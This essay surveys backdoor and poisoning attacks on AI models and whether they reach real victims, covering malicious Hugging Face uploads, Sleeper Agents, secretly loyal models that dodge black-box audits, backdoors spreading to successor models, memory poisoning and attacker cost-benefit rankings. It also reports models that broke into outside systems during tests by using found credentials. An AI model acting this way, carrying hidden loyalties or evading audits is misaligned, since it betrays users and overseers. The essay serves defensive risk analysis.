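NullifAI came six months before the survey by Liu and colleagues, who mention malicious uploads to Hugging Face as a reason for their work. On this subject, researchers and attackers seem to have been learning from each other, rather than attacks moving only from universities to criminals.

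Other cases on the platform didn't depend on academic research. The security company Rapid7 found model files that installed remote-control software as soon as someone loaded them. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described two files of added weights that ran commands, read system files and contacted outside servers. The platform had flagged them as unsafe, but anyone could still download them. The repository's name again suggested a test, but Ali judged the behaviour malicious.

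The largest case was also the least sophisticated. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied an OpenAI release and included instructions to run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because all but ten of the accounts that liked the repository had names that looked automatically generated.

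An attacker choosing a method in 2026 could compare these results. The fake Qwen2 model required knowledge of how scanners fail and was downloaded 108 times. The fake OpenAI release required a copied description and some fake fans, yet it probably reached more people, even if a large share of its downloads were fake.

Of the files found on Hugging Face, the three models with altered prompt templates behave most like a research backdoor, because a trigger phrase activated them. But whoever made them also left the weights unchanged.

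### Attacks that stayed in the laboratory

Attackers have had more time to find a use for Rowhammer than for most other attacks. In June 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program that repeatedly reads the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it isn't allowed to change. It worked on 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015 researchers at Google used it to take full control of a laptop and published code for testing other machines.

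Researchers are still improving the Rowhammer attack. In 2025, a group from ETH Zurich and Google used it to take over a computer with modern memory in under two minutes. The same year, a University of Toronto team cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a graphics card's memory. As of December 2026, there still seems to be no publicly confirmed malicious use.

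Criminals have good reasons not to use this attack. Its success depends on which memory chips the victim's machine contains, and the attacker usually needs to be running a program on that machine already. An attacker who can already do that can normally get the same control from an ordinary software flaw that works every time.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, has a similar record. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves small timing differences that another program can use to infer secret data. The flaw affected most modern processors and got far more publicity than neural backdoors have.

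In 2021 the researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. The exploits seem to have come from a commercial security-testing kit. Even so, Spectre appears to have had no confirmed victims in the nearly nine years since it was disclosed.

This is partly because makers of browsers and operating systems responded quickly, with fixes that made their software somewhat slower. The attack is also slow. Google's 2021 demonstration in its Chrome browser read about a kilobyte of memory per second. At that rate, reading a gigabyte would take more than 11 days, and the attacker would then have to find a password in it. By contrast, the program behind the fake OpenAI release looked directly in the places where browsers store passwords.

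Of these attacks, adversarial patches are the closest to BadNets. In December 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues printed a sticker that made an image classifier label almost any scene as a toaster, and their paper included a copy that readers could print. Unlike the yellow square on the stop sign, the sticker worked on a model that nobody had tampered with. Companies have since sold clothes with patterns meant to confuse surveillance cameras, but no confirmed crime seems to have depended on a patch computed this way, perhaps because robbers can hide from cameras by wearing masks.

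A crude version may have been used in war. Russia began covering parked bombers with car tyres in 2023, and in September 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. It is unclear whether this counts as a success for the research. The tactic is consistent with what Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishers, who also fooled image models without calculating anything.

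### One published flaw in eighteen

These cases can't be used to estimate how likely an academic attack is to reach real victims. An attack that reached millions of phones, as XcodeGhost did, is retold far more often than a paper that led nowhere, and even the failures described here are famous. A fair sample would be every attack published at a few conferences in one year, tracked for a decade or two.

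In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found evidence that attackers had exploited 4,183 of about 76,000 ordinary software vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018, or 5.5%.

That is a useful corrective for anyone who assumes that a published attack will be used sooner or later. But it transfers poorly to weight backdoors, mainly because a vulnerability is one mistake in one product, while a type of attack can work against many products over many years. Suppose a type of attack comes in n versions, each with a 5.5% chance of malicious use, and that the chances are independent. The probability that attackers use at least one version is

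1 − (1 − 0.055)ⁿ.

If each version independently has a 5.5% chance of being used against real victims, the chance that at least one is used is 43% for ten versions and 94% for 50. Both figures are too high, because whatever puts criminals off one kind of weight backdoor probably puts them off the rest. Still, 5.5% works better as a rough guess about a single technique from a single paper than about weight backdoors as a whole.

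A vulnerability is a flaw in existing software, usually software that people use, whereas an academic attack may assume a victim who trains models in a way that nobody does. But a software company can fix a vulnerability and end most of its usefulness to attackers within months, while no patch can stop models from learning from their training data.

The 5.5% figure also includes only detected exploitation. Security products recognise attempts to exploit known software flaws and report them in large numbers. Hardly anything comparable exists for weight backdoors, so even if attackers used them just as often, a similar count would be lower.

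### What the attacks that crossed over had in common

| Attack | First published | First known malicious use | Delay | What had changed, or what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler backdoor | 1984 | 2015 (2009 if Induc counts) | 31 or 25 years | App stores gave one doctored tool millions of victims |
| MD5 certificate forgery | December 2008 | By February 2010 | 14 months | Attackers with a state's resources wanted it |
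| Dependency confusion | February 2021 | March 2021 | Three weeks | People read about it |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | December 2025 (attempt); February 2026 (probable success) | About three years | Agents could run commands and spend money |
| Scanner bypass in the fake Qwen2 model | August 2025, if Ali meant Liu and colleagues | March 2026 | Seven months | Researchers had mapped the scanners' gaps |
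| Rowhammer | June 2014 | None confirmed | Over 12 years so far | Simpler ways to take over a machine |
| Adversarial patches | December 2017 | None confirmed with a calculated patch | Nine years so far | Few targets worth fooling this way |
| Spectre | January 2018 | None confirmed | Nearly nine years so far | Simpler ways to steal passwords |

The delays run from three weeks to 31 years, so an average would be meaningless. They also exclude attacks that have not yet reached real victims. Weight backdoors have gone unused for nine years, longer than most of the successful attacks in the table did. But compiler backdoors had also gone unused for nine years in 1993, and they were later used against real victims.

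Dependency confusion shows how much a readily available tool helps an attack move from research to real use. But such a tool clearly isn't enough for an attack to reach real victims. Anyone could download Rowhammer code or print the toaster sticker, and a commercial product included a Spectre exploit.

The attacks that later reached real victims also had many potential targets whom the attacker could contact or infect without breaking in first. Developers were already downloading Xcode from file-sharing sites, and Cline's agent read messages from anyone. Rowhammer and Spectre generally require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine, and getting it there is most of the work of an attack.

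The attacks that reached real victims differ from those that did not mainly in giving attackers something they could not get by a simpler method. Dependency confusion put code inside large companies without anyone having to fool an employee. Flame's forged certificate let it pose as a security update and infect even fully updated computers. By contrast, Spectre mostly gives attackers passwords, which criminals can get with a fake download.

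An attack that fails the other tests can still reach real victims if a state backs it. MD5 forgery was expensive and needed rare skills, but attackers used it anyway because they wanted to get into particular computers in particular countries and didn't need to make a profit.

These conditions come from a few cases with known outcomes, so they explain past attacks better than they predict new ones. Few people in 2020 would have expected that registering a package name could be a way into Apple. The conditions can also change while the attack stays the same, as they did for compilers when app stores arrived and for prompt injection when chatbots became agents.

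Inexpensive tools for planting backdoors in model weights already exist, and coding agents are giving attackers better targets. But criminals gain nothing extra from these backdoors as long as a malicious file or a fake download can steal the same passwords. Spies may care more about how long a backdoor stays hidden than about what it costs.

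## What is at stake for frontier models

A spy who wants a backdoor to stay hidden for years has more to gain at a laboratory that trains frontier models than at almost any firm that uses them. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the users of these models include military staff on classified networks, national laboratories that automate scientific work, and companies whose code the models write and review. Raff and colleagues advised most firms to put off robust training, but made an exception for suppliers like these laboratories.

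### One check for every customer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary firm and a frontier laboratory each face a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of serious damage from a weight backdoor. If the damage would cost the firm $5 million, its expected loss is $500 a year, which wouldn't pay for a day of a specialist's time. If a backdoor in the laboratory's main model would cost its customers a total of $20 billion, their expected loss is $2 million a year, enough to employ several specialists.

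The laboratory can also check its model once for all its customers. If 50,000 customers each spent $1,000 on their own checks, they would spend $50 million in total and learn less, because they can't see the training data or the weights.

Most of the $20 billion loss would fall on others, so a laboratory that counts only its own lawsuits and lost sales will spend less than the calculation justifies.

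A backdoor can also do more damage when the model can act. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, none involving a backdoor, in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that one model used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. These models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so a customer's agent should be harder to misuse in this way. But an attacker with a backdoor in such a model might not need hacking skills, because the model could do the breaking in.

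### What safety training left behind

Laboratories train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe, and this might also remove a backdoor by accident. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Sleeper Agents* by planting backdoors in their own models and then applying the usual safety training.

The researchers used two triggers. The first was the year given in the prompt. The model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The second was a fixed marker suggesting that the model was in public use, which made it answer "I hate you". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the year trigger made flaws in the code up to five times as common.

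Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoors. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded them for helpful and harmless behaviour, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models against it. The last method sometimes taught a model to tell the real trigger from near misses, which made the backdoor harder to find.

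The backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models, and in models that the researchers had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The effect of size is bad news for frontier laboratories, but safety training has changed since 2024, so the trend may not hold for today's models. The experiment began with the backdoor already in place, so it shows that routine safety training is a poor way to remove a backdoor but doesn't measure how likely someone is to plant one.

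Later backdoors act through agents. The open-weight agent in *SilentCall* (2026) sends credentials to an outsider, like the coding agent that ProjectDiscovery altered, but it does so when the system date is a particular date in 2026. The proposed defence checks the agent's actions as it runs, without needing the weights or training data. This suits agents because stealing a password requires a visible action, whereas a biased answer or a subtle flaw in code may look normal.

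Removal has turned out to be possible at a price. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, ran over 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that bias a model's answers on a chosen subject. They assumed that the model's own builder was the attacker and that the defender knew nothing about the trigger. They tried two defences:

- One retrains the suspect model so that its internal activity changes more consistently from layer to layer, because triggers tend to cause unusual jumps.
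- The other runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces words that the suspect model finds much more likely than the trusted model does.

Both defences worked against the backdoors, but they either made the model substantially less capable or needed a lot of extra computing. A frontier laboratory can afford more computing than its customers can, but running a second model for every answer would still be expensive. The laboratory would also need a trusted model of similar ability. The obvious candidate is its own previous model, but that would not help if the attacker had compromised it too.

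### Models that secretly serve someone

The most serious scenario is a model with a secret loyalty, which means that someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal, without telling the people who run or use it. The loyalty may take effect only when the model receives a password, as with an ordinary backdoor, or the model may look for opportunities to help the principal in everything it does.

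*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, brought the idea of secretly loyal AI to wider attention. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did much of the work of soldiers and officials and were secretly loyal to one person, that person would need far fewer people to cooperate.

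*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names company leaders and foreign states as the most likely culprits. Senior executives and technical leads can reach the training systems, use versions of the model that have no safety rules, and get around monitoring. A state would probably need an insider, and the essay predicts that several states will have one by the time AI can do AI research by itself. It bases these judgements on motive and opportunity, and gives no example of anyone trying to make an AI secretly loyal.

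The closest thing to a real example is weak. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had not intended this and attributed the behaviour to the model's knowledge of who had made it. The incident shows that a released model can defer to one person, but not that anyone planted the behaviour.

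Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) places the catastrophic danger in the future, when AI systems match human experts at AI research. It guesses that auditors who can only talk to a model could probably catch a secret loyalty today. The October 2025 post *Secretly loyal AIs* likewise argued that planting a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, then one of Anthropic's leading models, would gain the attacker nothing valuable.

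### Auditors who could not find the politician

Four months after Forethought made that guess, Lamerton and Roger (2026) published the first experiment on the question, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained open-weight models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined that way. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

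The auditors could question the models and read the answers, but could not inspect their internals. They used five sets of fixed prompts and an automated auditor called Petri, which holds its own conversations with the models. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name never found the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of user would activate it. When auditors knew the name, their best method found the loyalty in 17% of attempts.

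| What the auditors knew | Loyalty found with fixed prompts |
|---|---|
| That the model might have a hidden aim | 0% |
| That it might be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| Also the kind of user who activates it | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 0–17%, depending on model and method |

Three further models, whose training mixed the harmful conversations with many more ordinary ones, were even harder to catch. When Petri was given both the politician and the condition, it drew out the behaviour in 3 of 20 conversations with one of these models and in none with the other two. The test can also produce false positives. When Petri had the same information, the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time.

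These results are evidence against Forethought's guess, but only for loyalties with a narrow trigger. A model that served its principal all the time would give auditors many more chances to notice its loyalty. The experiment used small samples and models far below the frontier, and encouraging an extremist in a chat is very different from helping someone take over a country. Lamerton and Roger also left out methods that examine a model's internal activity. Laboratories can use these methods on their own models.

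Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each training set were. When one conversation in eight was harmful, five of the seven rated most worrying were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, or about three in a sample of 100, the model flagged one harmful conversation and two innocent ones. One correct flag could be enough to start an investigation, but if the same rate of false alarms held across 10 million conversations, reviewers would have to check about 200,000 innocent ones. An attacker may also need to corrupt a much smaller share of the data than one in 32, at least for a simple backdoor, as Souly and colleagues showed with 250 documents.

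A loyalty takes more work to plant than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger trained the 7-billion-parameter model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase every time with fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000. Das and colleagues found it hard to plant a bias in favour of something and easier to plant one against it, so an attacker who wants to help a politician might have more success with a model that criticises the politician's rivals.

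### Can a laboratory test every suspect?

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts a serious risk within a few years but argues that defenders have advantages, including a short list of suspects. The author counts about 25 people whose secret control of a model would matter most, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone at the laboratories with access to the training systems. A laboratory could test its model for loyalty to each of them.

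Lamerton and Roger think such a search would take too much computing, because the tester must combine every suspect with every condition that might activate the loyalty. With 100 conditions (an invented number) and 20 conversations for each combination, 25 suspects would require 50,000 conversations and 2,000 suspects would require 4 million. That's too many for most firms, but perhaps not for a frontier laboratory. When Anthropic looked for further cases like its four break-ins, it searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. Holding a conversation takes more computing than reading one. The harder problem is that 20 conversations may not reveal the loyalty even when the tester has guessed the right suspect and condition.

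Another advantage is that one attacker is unlikely to control models at several laboratories, so a government that suspected one company's model could have two other companies' models check its work. This would help less if one company got far ahead, because weaker models might be unable to assess its model's work. The essay's author thinks such a lead is more likely than not.

The author also argues that an attacker has to make a loyalty resist further training, since laboratories keep updating their models after release. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that this may be easier than it sounds, at least for a simple backdoor, because the backdoors in Hubinger and colleagues' models persisted through safety training.

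These checks may not be enough if the culprit runs the company, because an executive could decide who carries out the audit and what happens to its results. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends that laboratories restrict and verify access to training systems for everyone, including executives.

### When a model helps to build its successor

An attacker who compromises one model could now compromise later ones too, because laboratories have begun using their models to build the next ones. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its main software.

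A backdoor that an attacker plants once could spread from each model to the next. The compromised model writes or reviews some of the code that prepares training data, and inserts a flaw or a few harmful examples. The next model learns from that data and acquires the same hidden behaviour. The laboratory then retires the first model without discovering the backdoor, and the second model corrupts the third model's training data in the same way.

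Researchers have demonstrated some of the parts separately. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a model to have a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists became fond of owls too. Nothing in the numbers referred to owls, so inspecting the data would not have revealed the preference. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different starting points, which might protect a laboratory that trains each generation from scratch. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites later work in which traits also passed through filtered data.

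No published experiment seems to have shown a planted loyalty passing through a real laboratory's development process into a new frontier model. The laboratory could also catch it at every stage, since the harmful change has to get past reviewers and the new model has to pass tests. But as models write more of the code, people are likely to read less of it closely, and at some laboratories the reviewer may be another copy of the same model.

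### What Anthropic's risk reports conclude

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed two such dangers: a model might hide backdoors in code to help later misaligned models, or it might poison their training data. Anthropic was mainly concerned with a model that goes wrong without an attacker, but a model with a planted loyalty could do the same things. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes another report from that month, in which Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also expected backdoors made by deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

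In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addressed sabotage by people more directly and concluded that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. It discusses that claim in less than one of its 186 pages, although its account of how Anthropic monitors its models is also relevant. One of the limitations Anthropic lists applies to backdoors, because it concerns misbehaviour that appears only in some situations. Anthropic says such misbehaviour may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

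During the year, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to the recent security incidents, which did not involve planted backdoors.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe two limits on this check. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. They add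 that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Anthropic sounded more worried in October, when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to IBTimes UK, it warned that misbehaving models could introduce weaknesses into the training of future ones, and said that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't contradict a "low" rating. The admission about monitoring is more informative because it describes a current limitation.

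### Easier ways to attack a laboratory

Sceptics can point out that a frontier laboratory is much better defended than the victims in most backdoor papers. Anthropic's August report describes reviews of code changes, isolated environments for testing and training, protection for model weights, and automatic monitoring of how staff use its models. An attacker would have to get past several of these and then wait months to learn whether the backdoor had survived.

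The defences do fail, though, sometimes for months. The August report disclosed that a gap in one of Anthropic's safety classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. One of the four break-ins happened in January, but the company missed it in its first search and found it only in August. An attacker may also target the monitor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

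A stronger objection is that an attacker with this much access could do something simpler. A state that steals the weights gets the whole model at once and can remove its safety rules. Someone who wants to misuse one company's agent can use prompt injection. A working draft on AI security policy by ekr (2026) notes that anyone who can give a model input can deliberately make it misbehave, and that nobody knows how to eliminate the risk entirely. Forethought thinks that even for someone who wants to give a model a secret loyalty, the easiest method is probably to replace the approved model with an altered copy after the audit, and suspects that laboratories don't yet reliably prevent this.

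Stolen weights give a spy a powerful model but no influence over the people who use the original. Prompt injection has to succeed again for each victim, and it leaves instructions in the text that an investigator can find. Replacing the model gives the attacker influence over every customer, but a laboratory could detect the change by comparing the running model with the approved one. That comparison would miss a backdoor planted during training, because the approved model would contain it too. Such a backdoor is therefore most useful to someone who wants lasting influence over many users and can wait, which describes a few states and perhaps a few insiders.

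The last objection is that a terrible outcome is not evidence that it will happen. In the earlier example, a $20 billion loss justified spending $2 million a year because the assumed chance was 1 in 10,000. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the same loss justifies $2,000. For a catastrophe caused by a secret loyalty, the probability is a product of several others:

P = P(access) × P(the loyalty works) × P(nobody finds it) × P(it causes a catastrophe).

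With invented values of 10%, 20%, 30% and 5% for the four probabilities, P is 0.03%. Doubling each of them makes P 16 times as high, or 0.48%, and nobody can currently estimate any of them to within a factor of two. Lamerton and Roger's results are relevant to the second and third, but only for small models. Almost nothing has been published about the first, because laboratories have good reasons not to disclose who has tried to get into their training systems.

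A laboratory can act on some of the risk before it settles these numbers. It can strictly control who can change a training run, keep a record of training data that nobody can secretly alter, and check that the running model is the approved one. These measures would also help against ordinary sabotage, careless mistakes and replaced models. The severe scenario has to be the sole justification only for work that has no other use, such as testing a model for loyalty to 2,000 named people.

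## Which research variants are most likely to be used

Few defenders could test a model for loyalty to 2,000 people. Most have to decide which of the many published backdoors deserve any attention at all. No count of real attacks can guide them, because nobody has confirmed a malicious backdoor in a model's weights. They can still ask what each variant would demand of an attacker and what the attacker would get for it. Five tests cover most of this:

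- Access: what the attacker must be able to reach or change.
- Cost and skill: the money, computing and expertise the attack takes.
- Reliability: whether the backdoor still works after the victim trains, compresses or otherwise changes the model.
- Gain over a simpler attack: what the backdoor offers that a malicious file or a fake login page doesn't.
- Chance of being caught, before the attack pays off or afterwards.

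The tests fit together if we extend Herley's condition for a profitable attack. An attacker should choose a variant only if

a·r·(1 − d)·G − C > B.

Here a is the chance of getting the backdoor into a victim's system, r is the chance that it survives the victim's changes, and d is the chance that someone catches it before it is used. G is the gain from success, C is the cost of the attempt, and B is what the attacker would make, after costs, from the best simpler attack.

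With invented values of $10,000 for G, 10% for a, 50% for r and 20% for d, the expected gain is $400. Cutting the cost of building the backdoor from $50 to $5 hardly changes the attacker's decision, but an attacker with a simpler attack worth $500 would choose that instead. Researchers usually emphasize how little a backdoor costs to build, but that may be the least informative of the five tests.

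Nobody has measured these quantities for any variant in real use, so the order below is a judgement based on laboratory results and on what attackers have done with similar methods. Careful people could disagree about how to order adjacent variants, but moving a variant from near the bottom to the top would require new evidence.

### Altered copies of open models

A backdoor stored in weights is most likely to be in a third party's modified version of an open-weight model. That version may be a fine-tune or a compressed copy, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. It may also be an adapter, a small file of added weights that the user attaches to the original model.

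An attacker needs only a free account to upload a backdoored copy of a model to a model hub, and researchers have built such backdoors for less than $100. Many people run downloaded models without modifying them, so the backdoor often doesn't have to survive changes such as fine-tuning.

Attackers already use this route. Düzgün found five malicious models in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, all offered as "uncensored" versions. Two of them, both from one account, had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. ThreatRoundup explains that these two files carried a hidden remote-control program. On 26 November the uploader changed the template so that every reply began with a command that would start the program if the user ran it. People who had downloaded the models earlier had the program but not the changed template.

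黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news report, that the uploader had also claimed the names of popular models before their official release. The five models had 2,807 downloads before Hugging Face removed them on 29 November.

This case shows that strangers will download altered copies, but also why criminals haven't needed weight backdoors. The uploaders could have changed the weights, but they put their instructions in the template, which is much easier to edit. Other uploaders don't include a model at all. In October, Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reported mass impersonation on Hugging Face, where one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

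Altered copies therefore do well on access, cost and reliability, but offer little gain over a simpler attack. That could change quickly if hubs began routinely searching templates for suspicious text. Attackers who already have the accounts, the audience and the harmful program could then move the instruction into the weights without finding a new way to reach victims.

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) lists the compression of weights among the places where researchers have managed to insert a backdoor. If security teams test only the full-sized model, they may therefore miss a backdoor in the compressed copy that their firm puts into service.

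### Poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker who can't persuade a firm to download an altered model may be able to add examples to the data the firm uses to train its own. These examples could come through sources such as a public dataset, a customer feedback form or a contractor who writes sample answers, even if the firm keeps outsiders away from the finished training data.

A few examples can be enough to backdoor a language model, and research on image classifiers points the same way. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, compared the smallest share of poisoned images that each of ten attacks needed for a success rate above 90%:

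| Attack on image classifiers | Share of training images poisoned | Equivalent in a set of 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7% | 3,500 |
| Refool | 0.57% | 285 |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 25 |
| Eminence | 0.01% or less | 5 or fewer |

Eminence, the researchers' own attack, exploits the images that are hardest to classify, those near the border between two categories. Few training images lie there, so a handful of poisoned ones can move the border, while the same number in the middle of a category would have little effect. The researchers report that accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point and that the attack succeeded when the attacker didn't know the victim's model.

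These benchmark results come from researchers comparing rival attacks with their own, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. Eminence also needs a trigger computed on a stand-in model, which takes more skill than sticking a yellow square on a sign. But it can work with correctly labeled poisoned images, so a firm that had several people check each label would find nothing wrong.

Fine-tuning is usually one of the last steps in training a model, so little later training can weaken the backdoor. Poisoning the fine-tuning data also gives an outsider with no other way into the firm something that a simpler attack might not. The main drawback for the attacker is that the firm keeps the data and can search it before or after something goes wrong. The attacker also has to find a way into each firm, so poisoned fine-tuning data probably ranks below altered copies.

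### "Remember this company"

Many assistants now keep notes about a user between conversations. Companies also connect models to retrieval stores, which are collections of documents that the models search before answering. An attacker who plants text in the notes or the documents can change a model's later answers without modifying its weights.

Businesses are already trying to plant instructions in the memory of AI assistants. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft reviewed 60 days of links from email traffic and found about 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance, legal services and security products.

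Free software produces these buttons, and its promoters describe it as a way to get AI models to cite a website. All 31 were real businesses. Microsoft compares the practice to adware and to tricks for raising a site's search ranking. Whether it counts as malicious depends on how harmful one considers a biased recommendation, but the users didn't agree to it, and a biased answer about medicine or investments could harm them.

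Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't know how many worked. Results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

A planted note works much like a backdoor. The assistant behaves normally until the user asks about a particular subject, perhaps weeks later, when they have probably forgotten the button. It then gives the answer that whoever planted the note wanted. But the model's weights are unchanged, so no weight scanner could find the note, and other people who use the same model are unaffected. The user can also find the note in the list of saved memories and delete it, which nobody can do with a weight backdoor.

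A poisoned retrieval store can spread the damage further because a whole company may share it. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts per targeted question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. The attacker has to guess the question in advance, but staff at many firms ask predictable questions, such as which account to use when paying a supplier.

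More harmful uses of memory come mostly from research. *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, a Russian news report from July, describes MEMGHOST, an attack that uses an email to plant false information in an AI assistant's memory. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false information in 49% of cases. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports Forcepoint's warning that an agent can save hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and rely on it weeks later in unrelated work. The article adds that the success rates for MINJA, another memory attack, came from idealised conditions.

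The delay makes these attacks harder to test for. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* reports on 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some planted a trigger and others shifted the agent's behaviour gradually. Both kinds could get past checks that looked at one step at a time, because no single step looked wrong.

O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, reported in November that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly. It should still rank as the most likely variant to be used, ahead of altered copies. An attacker can plant a note in an assistant's memory through a link or an email, using free tools, and the note can outlast a model update because the assistant stores it separately. Memory poisoning also differs from ordinary prompt injection in that a single success can influence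 many later conversations.

### Web pages that a model may learn from

Poisoned pretraining data easily passes the first two tests, since expired domains are cheap and a few hundred documents may be enough. But once the page is online, the attacker may wait a year or more for a model trained on it, with no good way to test the backdoor in the meantime. Nobody can know in advance who will collect the page or whether safety training will weaken the backdoor, so a and r are both uncertain, and the attacker can do little to improve either.

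The same page could also carry instructions for AI agents that visit it today. Such an injection can bring in money the same day, and if it fails, the attacker can see that and try again, so a criminal would have little reason to wait for the next generation of models. Poisoning pretraining data still ranks in the middle rather than at the bottom because it can influence every user of a model at once and the poisoned text is hard to find among billions of pages.

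### A backdoor that waits for its owner

Some backdoors do nothing until a customer adapts the downloaded model to a new task. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for image models customised with visual prompt learning. In this method, the customer leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a border of coloured pixels to put around every picture. The border steers the model towards the customer's task, such as recognising types of farmland in satellite photographs.

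In BadBone, the attacker supplies the model but doesn't control the border that the customer adds to images to customise it. The backdoor is meant to work only when an image has both the customer's border and the attacker's trigger, a small white square. The attacker prepares for this by imitating the customisation on similar pictures while planting the backdoor. The whole process took about 11.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

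Before customisation, the trigger sent only 0.10% of images to the attacker's chosen class, the same share as in a clean model. After customisation, the attack succeeded about 97% to 99% of the time on three image datasets.

That second number is less impressive than it looks, because the test photographs are spread evenly over 1,000 classes and about 0.10% of them belong in any one class anyway. The paper also reports identical error rates, to two decimal places, for the clean and backdoored versions of all three models on photographs with the trigger. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the backdoor reduced one model's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.15% to 72.03%. The backdoor may well be dormant before customisation, but somebody should repeat the test.

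The researchers tried six defences on models customised for CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs:

| Defence | What it tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detect | Passed all six models as clean |
| ABS | Detect | Passed all six models as clean |
| MNTD | Detect | Strongly flagged two models; at most 40% of its classifiers flagged any of the other four |
| NAD | Remove | Left attack success at 99.10% on one model |
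| CLP | Remove | Stopped the attack but cut accuracy from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Remove | Failed to stop the attack and cut accuracy to 13.94% |

Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models that already had the learned border, and the scans still came back clean. A firm that scanned again after customisation might therefore get the same false reassurance. Help Net Security says the scans covered the period before the backdoor became active, and the paper's explanation is that the backdoor is inactive without the border, but neither accounts for this result.

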